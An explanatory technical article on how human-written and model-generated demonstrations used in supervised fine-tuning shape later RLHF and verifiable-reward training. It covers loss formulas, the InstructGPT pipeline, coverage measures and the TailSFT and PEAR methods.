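# Human-written and model-generated examples for supervised fine-tuning before RLHF

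## What supervised fine-tuning does before RLHF

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage of language model training that comes after pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of text, and before reinforcement learning. Developers collect example prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. In the classic recipe, the next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes its own answers, a second model trained on people's preferences scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

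Some developers pay skilled people to write the examples. Others generate them with existing models, and many divide the work between people and models. How much the choice matters depends on what SFT contributes to the finished model.

### From continuing text to answering requests

Pretraining teaches a model only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Developers call the result a base model. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, describe base models as essentially text-completion models, whose training objective does not match the goal of following instructions.

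If someone prompts a base model with "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty," the model may continue with similar prompts, such as "Explain to a ten-year-old why the moon changes shape. Explain to a ten-year-old where rain comes from." This is a good continuation, because on the web a line like that could well open a list of classroom exercises, but it doesn't answer the question.

GPT-3, the OpenAI base model used in much of the early work, behaved similarly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave its largest version a French prompt asking for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, and it returned three more story assignments. When they showed it a short program and asked what one of the lists was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. They chose these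 prompts to illustrate the failure, and report that GPT-3 answered the programming question about half the time. So the base model often has the knowledge to answer but does not reliably treat a prompt as a request. SFT is the first attempt to make it do so.

### The training loss

A demonstration is one prompt with one answer, whoever or whatever wrote them. Call the prompt *x* and the answer *y*, and number the tokens of the answer *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. The model, with weights φ, gives every possible next token a probability. SFT adjusts the weights to lower this quantity, averaged over all the answer tokens in the dataset *D*:

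$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{\sum_{(x,y)\in D}|y|}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in the answer, and π_φ(*y_t* | *x*, *y*_{<t}) is the probability the model assigns to the next answer token, given the prompt and the earlier answer tokens. A token assigned a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore focuses most on tokens to which the model assigned a low probability.

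The SFT training objective has no term for whether an answer is true or useful, so it trains the model to reproduce a demonstration's mistakes as much as the rest of its text. The model also doesn't generate text during SFT. It predicts each token given the demonstration's earlier tokens, rather than tokens it generated itself.

The inner sum runs over the answer only. The model reads the prompt, but developers mask the prompt's tokens out of the loss because the aim is to teach the model to answer requests, not write them. In longer conversations, they usually also mask the user's turns, the system's instructions and the output of any tools. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, reports an SFT dataset of 44.5 billion tokens, of which 27.0 billion count in the loss. Because the loss is averaged over tokens, long answers weigh more than short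 ones. Mathematics and coding-agent examples make up 18.8% of that dataset's samples but 49.1% of the tokens in the loss.

Masking the whole prompt is conventional but may not be the best choice. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models, giving prompt and answer tokens different weights in the loss. The standard setting did not score best on average in any of their 15 pairings of a model with a dataset, and the best setting beat it by a relative 6.55% or so. The advantage persisted after a further round of direct preference optimization (DPO), a relative of RLHF that takes less compute and learns from people's or models' comparisons without a separate reward model. However, they chose the best of 35 settings using the same benchmarks that measured the gain, which inflates it, and the gain was under 3% in about half the pairings.

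### The three steps of InstructGPT

Later work followed the pipeline of InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built from GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors chosen by a screening test. The pipeline has three steps, each with its own set of prompts. The contractors wrote some of the prompts, and customers entered some through OpenAI's web interface.

| Step | Training prompts | From annotators | From customers | What annotators supplied |
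|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The annotators wrote answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on them with the masked loss. The annotators thought up fewer separate tasks than the figure of roughly 13,000 suggests, because they often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers sampled different sets of those examples to make multiple training items. The answers were also short, averaging 38 tokens on annotator-written prompts, compared with roughly 3,000 loss-bearing tokens per example in Rufus-Air.

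Ouyang and colleagues trained on this data for 16 epochs. After the first epoch, the model got worse at predicting the exact words of held-out demonstrations. This rise in held-out loss is ordinarily a sign to stop, but further training kept improving the model's own answers, as measured by both reward model scores and human ratings. The team therefore chose its final SFT model by reward score.

**The reward model.** For each prompt, an annotator ranked between four and nine answers that earlier models had written. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, so one sitting produces a good deal of data. From these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. For a prompt with *K* answers, the loss is

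$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where *y_w* is the answer that the annotator preferred, *y_l* the other one, θ the reward model's weights, and σ the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The gap between two scores is thus a prediction about people. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means that an annotator should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The annotators themselves agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward model had noisy judgements to learn from.

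**Reinforcement learning.** In the last step nobody writes or ranks anything. The model in training, which at this stage goes by the name of policy, receives a customer's prompt and samples an answer. The reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then changes the policy's weights so that answers with better-than-expected scores become more probable, and it limits how far any one update can go. The quantity that training tries to raise is

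$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\phi}\left[\,r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\phi(z)\big]$$

- π_φ is the policy, and *y* ~ π_φ means that the policy itself wrote the answer *y* to the prompt *x*. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over many such cases.
- *r_θ*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score, with the reward model now frozen.
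- π^SFT is the SFT model, also frozen. The logarithm compares how probable the answer is under the policy with how probable it was after SFT. Its average over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another.
- β sets the price of moving away. InstructGPT used 0.02.
- *z* is a passage from the pretraining data, and γ, set at 27.8, is the weight on continuing to predict such passages well. This term is an addition that kept scores on older language benchmarks from falling. With γ at zero, what remains is the usual RLHF objective.

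The KL penalty is there because a reward model only approximates what people like. A policy trained to maximize reward will eventually find answers that the reward model overrates, and keeping it near the SFT model makes this less likely. With a coefficient of 0.02, the penalty on one token is small, but it grows over a whole answer because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. If the policy gives each token of a 100-token answer twice the probability it had after SFT, the logarithm of the probability ratio is about 69 and the penalty is about 1.4, more than enough to cancel a one-point gain in reward.

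Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the largest GPT-3 85% of the time. GPT-3 did better with a good set of worked examples in its prompt than without them, the SFT model did better still, and the models trained with reinforcement learning did best. This training took far less compute than pretraining. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second. The 175-billion-parameter SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the RLHF model 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3.

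The demonstrations influence the final model in several ways. Reinforcement learning starts from a model trained on them, and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to that starting point. For InstructGPT, the starting model was a separate version trained with two passes over the demonstrations and some pretraining text mixed in. The demonstrations also affect the reward model, because most of the answers that annotators ranked came from SFT models, so its training pairs mainly compare answers of that kind. Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues also shifted all reward scores so that the annotators' own answers averaged 0. A positive reward therefore meant that the reward model rated an answer above the average human demonstration.

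### Who wrote the prompt and who wrote the answer

Humans wrote both the prompt and the answer in every InstructGPT demonstration. That is no longer typical, and the terms "human data" and "synthetic data" are imprecise unless they are applied to the prompt and the answer separately. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources of prompts and answers separately for twelve earlier datasets.

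Two of the twelve datasets are human-human, meaning that people wrote both the prompts and the answers. One of these is Dolly, which has 15,011 pairs. Three are human-model, meaning that people wrote the prompts and models answered them. These include LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million real conversations with 25 models. The other seven are model-model, such as Alpaca, whose 52,002 prompts and answers all came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

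None of the twelve is model-human, with questions written by a model and answers written by people. The reason is probably cost. Answers usually take more work to write than questions, so a developer who is already paying people to write answers saves little by automating the questions, particularly when real users supply them for free.

When a model writes the answers, researchers call it the teacher and the model that trains on them the student. *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, sorts datasets by how they were made: expert annotation, distillation (copying a stronger teacher), and self-improvement, in which a model trains on its own revised output. This scheme is useful for classifying answers but doesn't specify where a teacher's prompts came from. LMSYS-Chat-1M and a fully model-generated dataset could both count as distillation,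 even though only LMSYS-Chat-1M contains prompts from real users.

Large current mixtures can be hard to classify as human-written or model-generated. For Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues assembled nine million examples from 17 public datasets and commissioned no new human writing. Several of those datasets already contained answers from models, including DeepSeek-R1, several Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, so Rufus-Air had many teacher models even though its developers ran none of them to produce its training examples.

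### RLHF and verifiable rewards

In RLHF, the reward comes from a model trained to predict what people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead uses a program to check the output, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running code against tests. This avoids the reward model's errors, but it works only where a program can tell a right answer from a wrong one, so tone, tact and essay quality are still left to RLHF.

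Current systems often add RLVR to RLHF, as in Rufus-Air, or use it instead, as the software company JetBrains did for its coding model Mellum 2 (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026, *Mellum 2 Technical Report*). Much of the recent evidence about SFT data therefore comes from models later trained with RLVR, and some of it may not apply to RLHF.

The Mellum team also dropped the KL penalty, and they describe doing so as common practice in large open projects. Without that penalty, and with no reward model trained on the SFT model's answers, the demonstrations influence the outcome mainly by setting the policy's starting point. The starting point matters in both methods because both learn from answers that the policy samples. Reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training.

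## How the quality of the examples affects the result of RLHF

The demonstrations used in SFT strongly influence which kinds of answer the model gives often afterward and which it rarely gives. This pattern carries over into RLHF through the KL penalty and the answers that the policy samples.

### The best policy under the KL penalty

The effect of the penalty can be derived exactly. For a single prompt *x*, and without InstructGPT's extra pretraining term, RLHF trains the policy π to maximize *J*(π), the policy's average reward minus β times its average value of log(π/π^SFT).

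Multiply the SFT probability of every possible answer by exp(*r*/β), then divide by the total, *Z*(*x*), so that the results add up to 1. This gives a new distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging shows that *r*(*x*, *y*) equals β log(π\*/π^SFT) + β log *Z*(*x*). If we put this in place of the reward in *J*, the SFT probabilities cancel:

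$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π and π\* are identical, so π\* is the best policy.

For two answers *a* and *b*, the formula implies that

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}=\frac{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(a\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(b\mid x)}\;\exp\left(\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

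RLHF thus multiplies the SFT model's odds between two answers by a factor that depends on their rewards. An answer that has zero probability after SFT still has zero probability after RLHF, and an answer that the SFT model almost never gives stays rare unless its reward advantage is large compared with β.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1. The table compares two SFT models that differ mainly in how often they give the best answer.

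| Answer | Reward | Model A after SFT | Model A after RLHF | Model B after SFT | Model B after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2 | 1% | 3.6% | 10% | 29.6% |
| Adequate | 1 | 59% | 77.2% | 50% | 54.4% |
| Poor | 0 | 40% | 19.3% | 40% | 16.0% |

For model A, the three products are 0.01 × e² ≈ 0.074, 0.59 × e ≈ 1.604 and 0.40 × 1 = 0.40. They add up to about 2.078, and 0.074 divided by 2.078 is 3.6%. Before RLHF, the two models have similar average rewards of 0.61 and 0.70. Afterwards the averages are 0.84 and 1.14, so RLHF has roughly tripled the gap.

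A β of 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but InstructGPT used 0.02. At that value, one extra point of reward multiplies the odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The ideal policy would then give the best answer practically all of the probability, whether that answer started at 1% or at 10%. In theory, a penalty this weak makes the SFT model matter very little.

In practice, training stops well short of that ideal. Reaching it would be bad, because the formula amplifies the reward model's mistakes as much as its good judgements. Ouyang and colleagues tried different values of β and found that human ratings were best at around 0.01 to 0.02. Ratings were poor both at 0, which removes the penalty, and at 2, which keeps the policy very close to the SFT model.

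Errors in the reward model are a second reason to care about the demonstrations. If the top-scoring answer in the table is really a bad one that the reward model overrates, Model B is the worse starting point, since RLHF raises its share of bad answers from 10% to 29.6%. It therefore helps if SFT makes good answers likely and superficially attractive bad answers rare.

Theorists use the same property to narrow the search for a good policy. If all rewards lie between 0 and *R*, the ideal policy can't raise any answer's probability by more than a factor of exp(*R*/β). *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) uses such a bound to rule out, before learning begins, policies that nearly always give the same answer. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) likewise derives guarantees that depend only on policies close to the reference model, which in ordinary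 RLHF is the SFT model.

### Whether the policy finds good answers

The formula describes where training would end if it ran perfectly. To get there, the policy has to come across the good answers while sampling. If an answer has probability *p*, the chance that it turns up at least once in *K* independent samples is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With 16 samples, model A has about a 15% chance of producing the best answer even once, and model B about 81%.

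When the model fails to produce a good answer, the effect on training depends on the reward. Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward is often just 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) points out that if every answer in the group is wrong, the policy learns nothing from that prompt, because all the rewards are the same.

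A reward model gives graded scores, so RLHF rarely runs out of signal in this way. A group of sampled answers that lacks the best answer still contains better and worse ones, and the policy can learn to prefer an adequate answer to a poor one. This sometimes leads gradually to better answers, but it can also leave the policy settled on second-best answers while the reward keeps rising, so the problem doesn't show in the training curves.

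Ouyang and colleagues sampled only about eight answers per prompt when they trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning (256,000 answers for about 31,000 prompts). The chance of sampling the best answer at least once in eight tries is about 8% for model A and 57% for model B. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, since what a policy learns on one prompt can carry over to similar ones.

Researchers describe a model that gives good answers a reasonable probability as having good coverage. Malladi and colleagues use a formal measure that compares a model π with π_D, the source of the SFT answers:

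$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi_D\,\|\,\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

This is the share of the source's answers that the model is at least *N* times less likely to give than the source is. Lower is better. An answer that the source gives 10% of the time and the model 1% of the time counts against the model at *N* = 10 but not at *N* = 100. The number of samples needed to recover the source's good answers grows roughly in proportion to *N*. Since the source's exact probabilities are usually unknown, researchers mostly measure coverage with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct.

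*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that good coverage at the start of training does not guarantee efficient learning for REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, with or without a KL penalty. Efficient learning depends on coverage at each step, and a policy can lose good answers while it is reinforcing others. The proof assumes exact gradients, so sampling noise alone does not explain the problem. One remedy in the same paper is to reset the reference model at intervals during training instead of keeping it fixed.

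### How demonstrations reach the reward model

If a reward model starts from the SFT model's weights, what the demonstrations taught the SFT model can directly affect the scores, but this effect was probably small in Ouyang and colleagues' work. They describe a reward model that starts from those weights, with the final layer replaced by one that outputs a score. However, they explain in the appendix that the final reward model started from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets, mostly for historical reasons. Starting it from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model gave similar results.

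The examples more plausibly affect the result through the answers that annotators compare, most of which came from SFT models. Suppose no demonstration responds to an ambiguous request with a clarifying question. The SFT models will seldom ask one, annotators will seldom see one to rank, and the reward model will have little basis for scoring one if the policy tries it later. Developers can reduce this problem by collecting new comparisons on the current policy's answers and retraining the reward model and the policy. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but only a minority of their comparisons came from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

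They also tested several starting points for RLHF, training on the demonstrations for one or two epochs and mixing in 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining text. Human ratings of the resulting models didn't depend much on the choice. But every version used the same demonstrations, so the test doesn't show how much the quality of the answers matters.

### When reinforcement learning makes up for a weak teacher

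By early 2024, many open models were trained with SFT on model-generated answers, then with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a strong model replaces human annotators as the judge. RLAIF seemed to bring large gains. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the gain came from using a weak teacher for SFT.

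The usual method used demonstrations from GPT-3.5 and judgements from the stronger GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues reproduced it on several open base models, using prompts from ShareGPT, a public dataset, with GPT-3.5's answers. They used 10% of the prompts for SFT. For each of the rest, GPT-4 chose between GPT-3.5's answer and the SFT model's, and they then trained the SFT model on these choices with DPO. As an alternative, they skipped the feedback and trained the base models on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

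GPT-4 judged each model's answers to 805 instructions against those of an older OpenAI model. Feedback could raise the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, although Llama 7B gained much less. SFT on GPT-4's answers, without feedback, did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the SFT answers and the feedback, the feedback stage added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

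This is striking because the setup favoured feedback, since the same model judged the training pairs and the final test. The amount of SFT data doesn't seem to explain the result, as Llama 7B did nearly as well after SFT on 10% of the prompts as on all of them. The better answers made the difference, and much of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning came from transferring GPT-4's abilities to a model that had first learned from GPT-3.5.

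Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation based on exploration. They simulated a choice among 100 possible answers, in which the teacher's answers ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. They improved the student using half a million pairs of its own answers and the formula for π\* with a β of 0.1. It still did worse than a student that only imitated the teacher, because its pairs contained almost no answers from the top of the range.

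But another of their experiments suggests that exploration is only part of the explanation. They swapped the comparison data of two students, Llama 7B and the much stronger Mistral 7B. Mistral's win rate was 71.1% when it learned from comparisons involving its own answers and 68.5% with those involving Llama's. Llama's was 45.0% with its own and 47.6% with Mistral's. The base model affected the win rate far more than whose answers were compared. The teacher's answers may have reduced the effect of the swap, because in the standard setup they made up half of every dataset.

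Using DPO may also have limited the gains, because DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons and doesn't sample new answers as it trains. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) cites a proof by Song and colleagues that such methods need better coverage in their comparison data than RLHF that samples during training.

Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to human demonstrations and human feedback. Writing a detailed answer is hard, and annotators may lack the knowledge or incentive to do it well, but they can still recognize a good answer. Human comparisons can therefore contain information that human demonstrations lack, whereas GPT-4 could write answers about as good as the ones it preferred. If that is right, RLHF should help less as the human-written answers get closer to what people prefer, but Sharma and colleagues didn't test this.

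### SFT scores and results after reinforcement learning

Larger and more recent experiments on how SFT affects later training mostly use RLVR, so they are less reliable for estimating the size of the effects in RLHF, which has graded rewards, a fallible reward model and usually a KL penalty.

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the set of demonstrations that produces the higher-scoring model after SFT also produces the better model after RLVR. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. In some experiments they varied the number of examples and epochs, and in others they chose different examples, such as the shortest, the longest or a random sample. They then trained each model with GRPO on mathematics problems, with 16 samples per question, and evaluated it on seven mathematics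 tests. The KL coefficient was zero, so the formula for π\* does not apply.

In one set of Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, the score after SFT explained 43% of the variation in the score after RLVR, which made it a useful guide but a poor basis for choosing the best model. Kang and colleagues found two better predictors, pass@64 and the loss on held-out demonstrations, which measures how well the model predicts examples it hasn't trained on. The table gives rank correlations with the final result, where 1 means the measure puts the models in exactly the right order.

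| What varied | Student | Score after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | n/a | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | n/a | 0.98 |

The last two rows have no entries for held-out loss because it isn't comparable across datasets. A model trained on short solutions would predict other short solutions well even if it was a poor starting point for RL. Pass@k is therefore more useful for choosing between human-written and model-generated answers. The evidence for pass@k is more limited than the size of the project suggests, because each prediction test used only 10 to 17 SFT models.

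Kang and colleagues also found that repeating the same examples for up to eight epochs gave better scores after SFT than two epochs did, but visibly worse results after RLVR. For the same amount of SFT compute, two epochs on half of the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RLVR. A second epoch therefore seems worthwhile, while many more improve the SFT score but hurt later learning. With Mistral, the SFT score kept rising for up to four epochs, but the final result levelled off after two. InstructGPT fits this pattern to some extent, with 16 epochs for its best SFT model and only two for the model used to start RLHF.

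SFT scores could also be misleading when choosing examples. Training on the shortest solutions, which were also the closest to the student models' own outputs, raised scores quickly. After RLVR, however, models trained on them did worse than models trained on a random sample, so a developer who selected data by SFT score alone would have kept the worse set.

### Changing the SFT loss to prepare for later training

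Two methods from 2026 use the same demonstrations but change how much the model learns from each one. Any difference after reinforcement learning must therefore come from the model's starting point, not from new information in the data.

Malladi and colleagues designed TailSFT to protect coverage. Standard SFT keeps raising the probability of every demonstration, including those the model can already reproduce easily, which can take probability away from other good answers. TailSFT records the loss on each answer before training. In every batch, it then skips the answers whose loss has fallen the most, so that training concentrates on those the model has not yet learned.

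On Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, TailSFT raised pass@16 (the share of problems solved at least once in 16 tries) over standard SFT in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and test in mathematics and code. The largest gain was from 24.2% to 41.0%, on a test of predicting a program's output. Results with a single try were mixed.

The higher coverage then helped in RLVR. In all five comparisons, the model that started from TailSFT finished with better single-try accuracy, by 1.2 to 3.9 percentage points. In all three coding comparisons, it was behind before RLVR and ahead afterwards, so choosing the model with the higher SFT score would have led to a worse final model. In one of them, the TailSFT model scored 51.4% against 53.0% before RLVR and 73.5% against 69.6% afterwards.

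*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a teacher's answer contains a promising first step that leads to success only through later steps the student would almost never take. Standard SFT still teaches the student the first step. During reinforcement learning, the student begins the same way, can't continue as the teacher did, and fails.

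Their method, PEAR, gives less weight to such steps. For each token of a demonstration, it compares the probability that the student assigns with the one that the teacher assigned. The weight on token *t* is the product of these ratios over all the tokens that come after it:

$$G_t=\gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi^{\text{teacher}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}$$

*T* is the length of the answer, and γ, set to 0.999, slightly reduces the weight of tokens far from the end. SFT then multiplies each token's usual loss by its weight. If the student assigns the rest of the teacher's answer a much lower probability than the teacher did, *G_t* is small and the student learns little from that token.

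This is a form of importance weighting, a standard way of using data from one distribution to estimate what would happen under another. Products of hundreds of ratios can become extremely large or close to zero, so Zhang and colleagues limit each ratio. A single later token can lower the weight by at most about 8% or raise it by at most 35%. Accounting for later tokens was essential. For the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, average accuracy in mathematics after RLVR was 26% with PEAR, 23% with standard SFT, and 18% when the weight depended on the current token alone.

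For a test on logic puzzles, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B generate roughly 100,000 correct solutions. They trained Qwen3 students on these solutions and then ran GRPO on Enigmata, a different collection of puzzles. The "RL only" column shows the accuracy of models that apparently went through GRPO without SFT.

| Student | RL only | Standard SFT, then RL | PEAR, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2.8% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
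| Qwen3 1.7B | 2.8% | 13.1% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.0% | 49.5% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.0% | 53.3% | 61.7% |

In mathematics, PEAR improved the average result after GRPO by 4 to 6 points for three students and by 25 points for a fourth. Standard SFT had worked unusually badly for the fourth student, leaving it at 14%, while another model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 28%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to an especially large mismatch between that student and the teacher.

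Their results also cast some doubt on pass@k as a predictor. They compared 19 models trained with different SFT losses, and the order after SFT often changed after GRPO. For the 1.7-billion-parameter student, the loss that scored best after SFT scored worst after GRPO. This loss trains only on tokens to which the model already assigns a high probability. Pass@k with a large *k* didn't always predict the order after GRPO either. It may work better for comparing datasets, as Kang and colleagues used it, than for comparing training methods.

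PEAR and TailSFT treat unfamiliar answers differently. TailSFT concentrates on answers that the student has not yet learned, while PEAR gives less weight to parts of an answer that lead to continuations the student is unlikely to produce. Both beat standard SFT, but they were tested on different models and data, so these results don't show how unfamiliar a demonstration should be to the student.

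PEAR would also be harder to use with human-written demonstrations, because it needs the teacher's probability for every token, which a human writer doesn't supply. Zhang and colleagues got good results using another model's probabilities in place of the teacher's, and the best substitute matched the single-try accuracy they got with the teacher's own probabilities. But the substitutes and the teacher were all Qwen3 models, and a model's probabilities might be a much rougher substitute for a person's.

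The PEAR experiment closest to ordinary RLHF tasks tests instruction following. After GRPO, the smallest Qwen3 student scored 57.7% on IFEval with PEAR, compared with 37.3% with standard SFT. Training with a learned reward model is left to future work.

### Reinforcement learning without SFT

In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by running RLVR directly on a base model, and the model learned to solve difficult mathematics problems without any SFT. This is the best-known support for the view that reinforcement learning can teach a model everything it needs, in which case the quality of the demonstrations would hardly matter. However, DeepSeek reported that the model's answers were hard to read and mixed languages, and it gave the main R1 model a round of SFT first.

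Some of Kang and colleagues' results support skipping SFT for certain models. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, SFT raised the initial score substantially, but most of the SFT datasets in one comparison led to a worse final result than running RLVR directly on the base model. The exceptions were a set of the longest solutions and a mixture of the longest and the shortest, which gave the best final results for this model, so whether SFT helped depended on the choice of demonstrations.

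Malladi and colleagues' measurements suggest why. For problems that Olmo 3 could sometimes solve before SFT, they estimated how much coverage standard SFT added and removed. It removed more than it added in 11 of their 18 combinations of data and test. If pretraining has already given a model good coverage of a subject, SFT can easily make the model a worse starting point.

The result was the opposite on the logic puzzles. The students in the "RL only" column, also Qwen3 base models, reached between 3% and 15%, while standard SFT took the two largest to about 50%. This is likely because Qwen3 had seen plenty of worked mathematics in pretraining but much less that resembled these puzzles, so it rarely produced a correct solution for GRPO to reinforce. If so, good coverage can come from pretraining, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and demonstrations matter most where pretraining hasn't supplied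 it.

A base model probably produces good answers for RLHF to reinforce more often on some prompts than on others. GPT-3 answered Ouyang and colleagues' programming question about half the time, so 16 samples would almost certainly include an attempt that a reward model could favour. A base model may produce a tactful reply to an upset customer, with a suitable tone and length, much more rarely. Sharma and colleagues kept a small SFT stage, although they mainly wanted to measure the effect of feedback, because earlier work had found that reinforcement learning needed SFT to succeed.

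## The case for skilled human annotators

If a model almost never gives a certain kind of good answer, reinforcement learning has little to reinforce. Developers can fix this by having people write such answers for SFT. Supporters of this approach argue that people can supply things that existing models can't.

Skilled annotators bring an understanding of what the user wants. Ouyang and colleagues asked their annotators to infer the intent behind each prompt, skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear, and consider things users want but rarely ask for, such as a true answer. Annotators can guess wrong, since they usually aren't the person who wrote the prompt.

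Skilled annotators can also supply expertise that is hard to put into rules. An experienced editor can often fix a paragraph without being able to say what was wrong with it, but an answer the editor writes still captures some of that skill. People also know local customs and facts that no existing model has learned, including facts about the new model itself. A teacher model writing examples about the new model's identity would be more likely to describe itself. The developers of PLLuM, a family of Polish models funded by Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs, wrote examples that teach the model its name, who made it and what it is for.

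Human answers also don't inherit a teacher model's errors. In *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus*, Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues (2025) warn that copying from existing models can pass on their biases, and that teams that never learn to create original data may come to depend on other developers' models. People make mistakes too, but fifty annotators' mistakes are probably more varied than those of one teacher model, which may repeat the same error across thousands of answers.

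### How skilled annotation works

OpenAI found its InstructGPT contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. A screening test measured how well candidates recognized potentially harmful text and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups. Those who passed went through onboarding, received detailed written instructions for each task, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

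It is hard to tell how much the screening helped. Ouyang and colleagues also hired people from the same vendors without testing them. These annotators agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened group did. However, they only judged answers, and nobody compared demonstrations written by screened and unscreened people. Writing a good answer may take more skill than recognizing one.

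The PLLuM project employed more than 50 annotators, all university graduates. Most tasks went to people with degrees in linguistics or other humanities, and technical tasks went to computer science graduates. New annotators trained for four weeks, and the team met weekly. A senior annotator with a PhD reviewed every example and gave the writer feedback. The team didn't measure how closely annotators agreed, because two good examples, such as e-mails on the same subject, can have very little in common.

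Their written guidelines require answers in correct, formal Polish even when the question is informal, unless the task calls for another style. If a user asks whether coffee is better than tea, the answer should explain that it depends on taste. If an answer says something is forbidden, it should name the regulation and its date. Writers must thoroughly paraphrase their sources and replace literal translations from English with natural Polish. Rules like these make the answers more consistent, which matters because the model also learns any differences in style between annotators during SFT.

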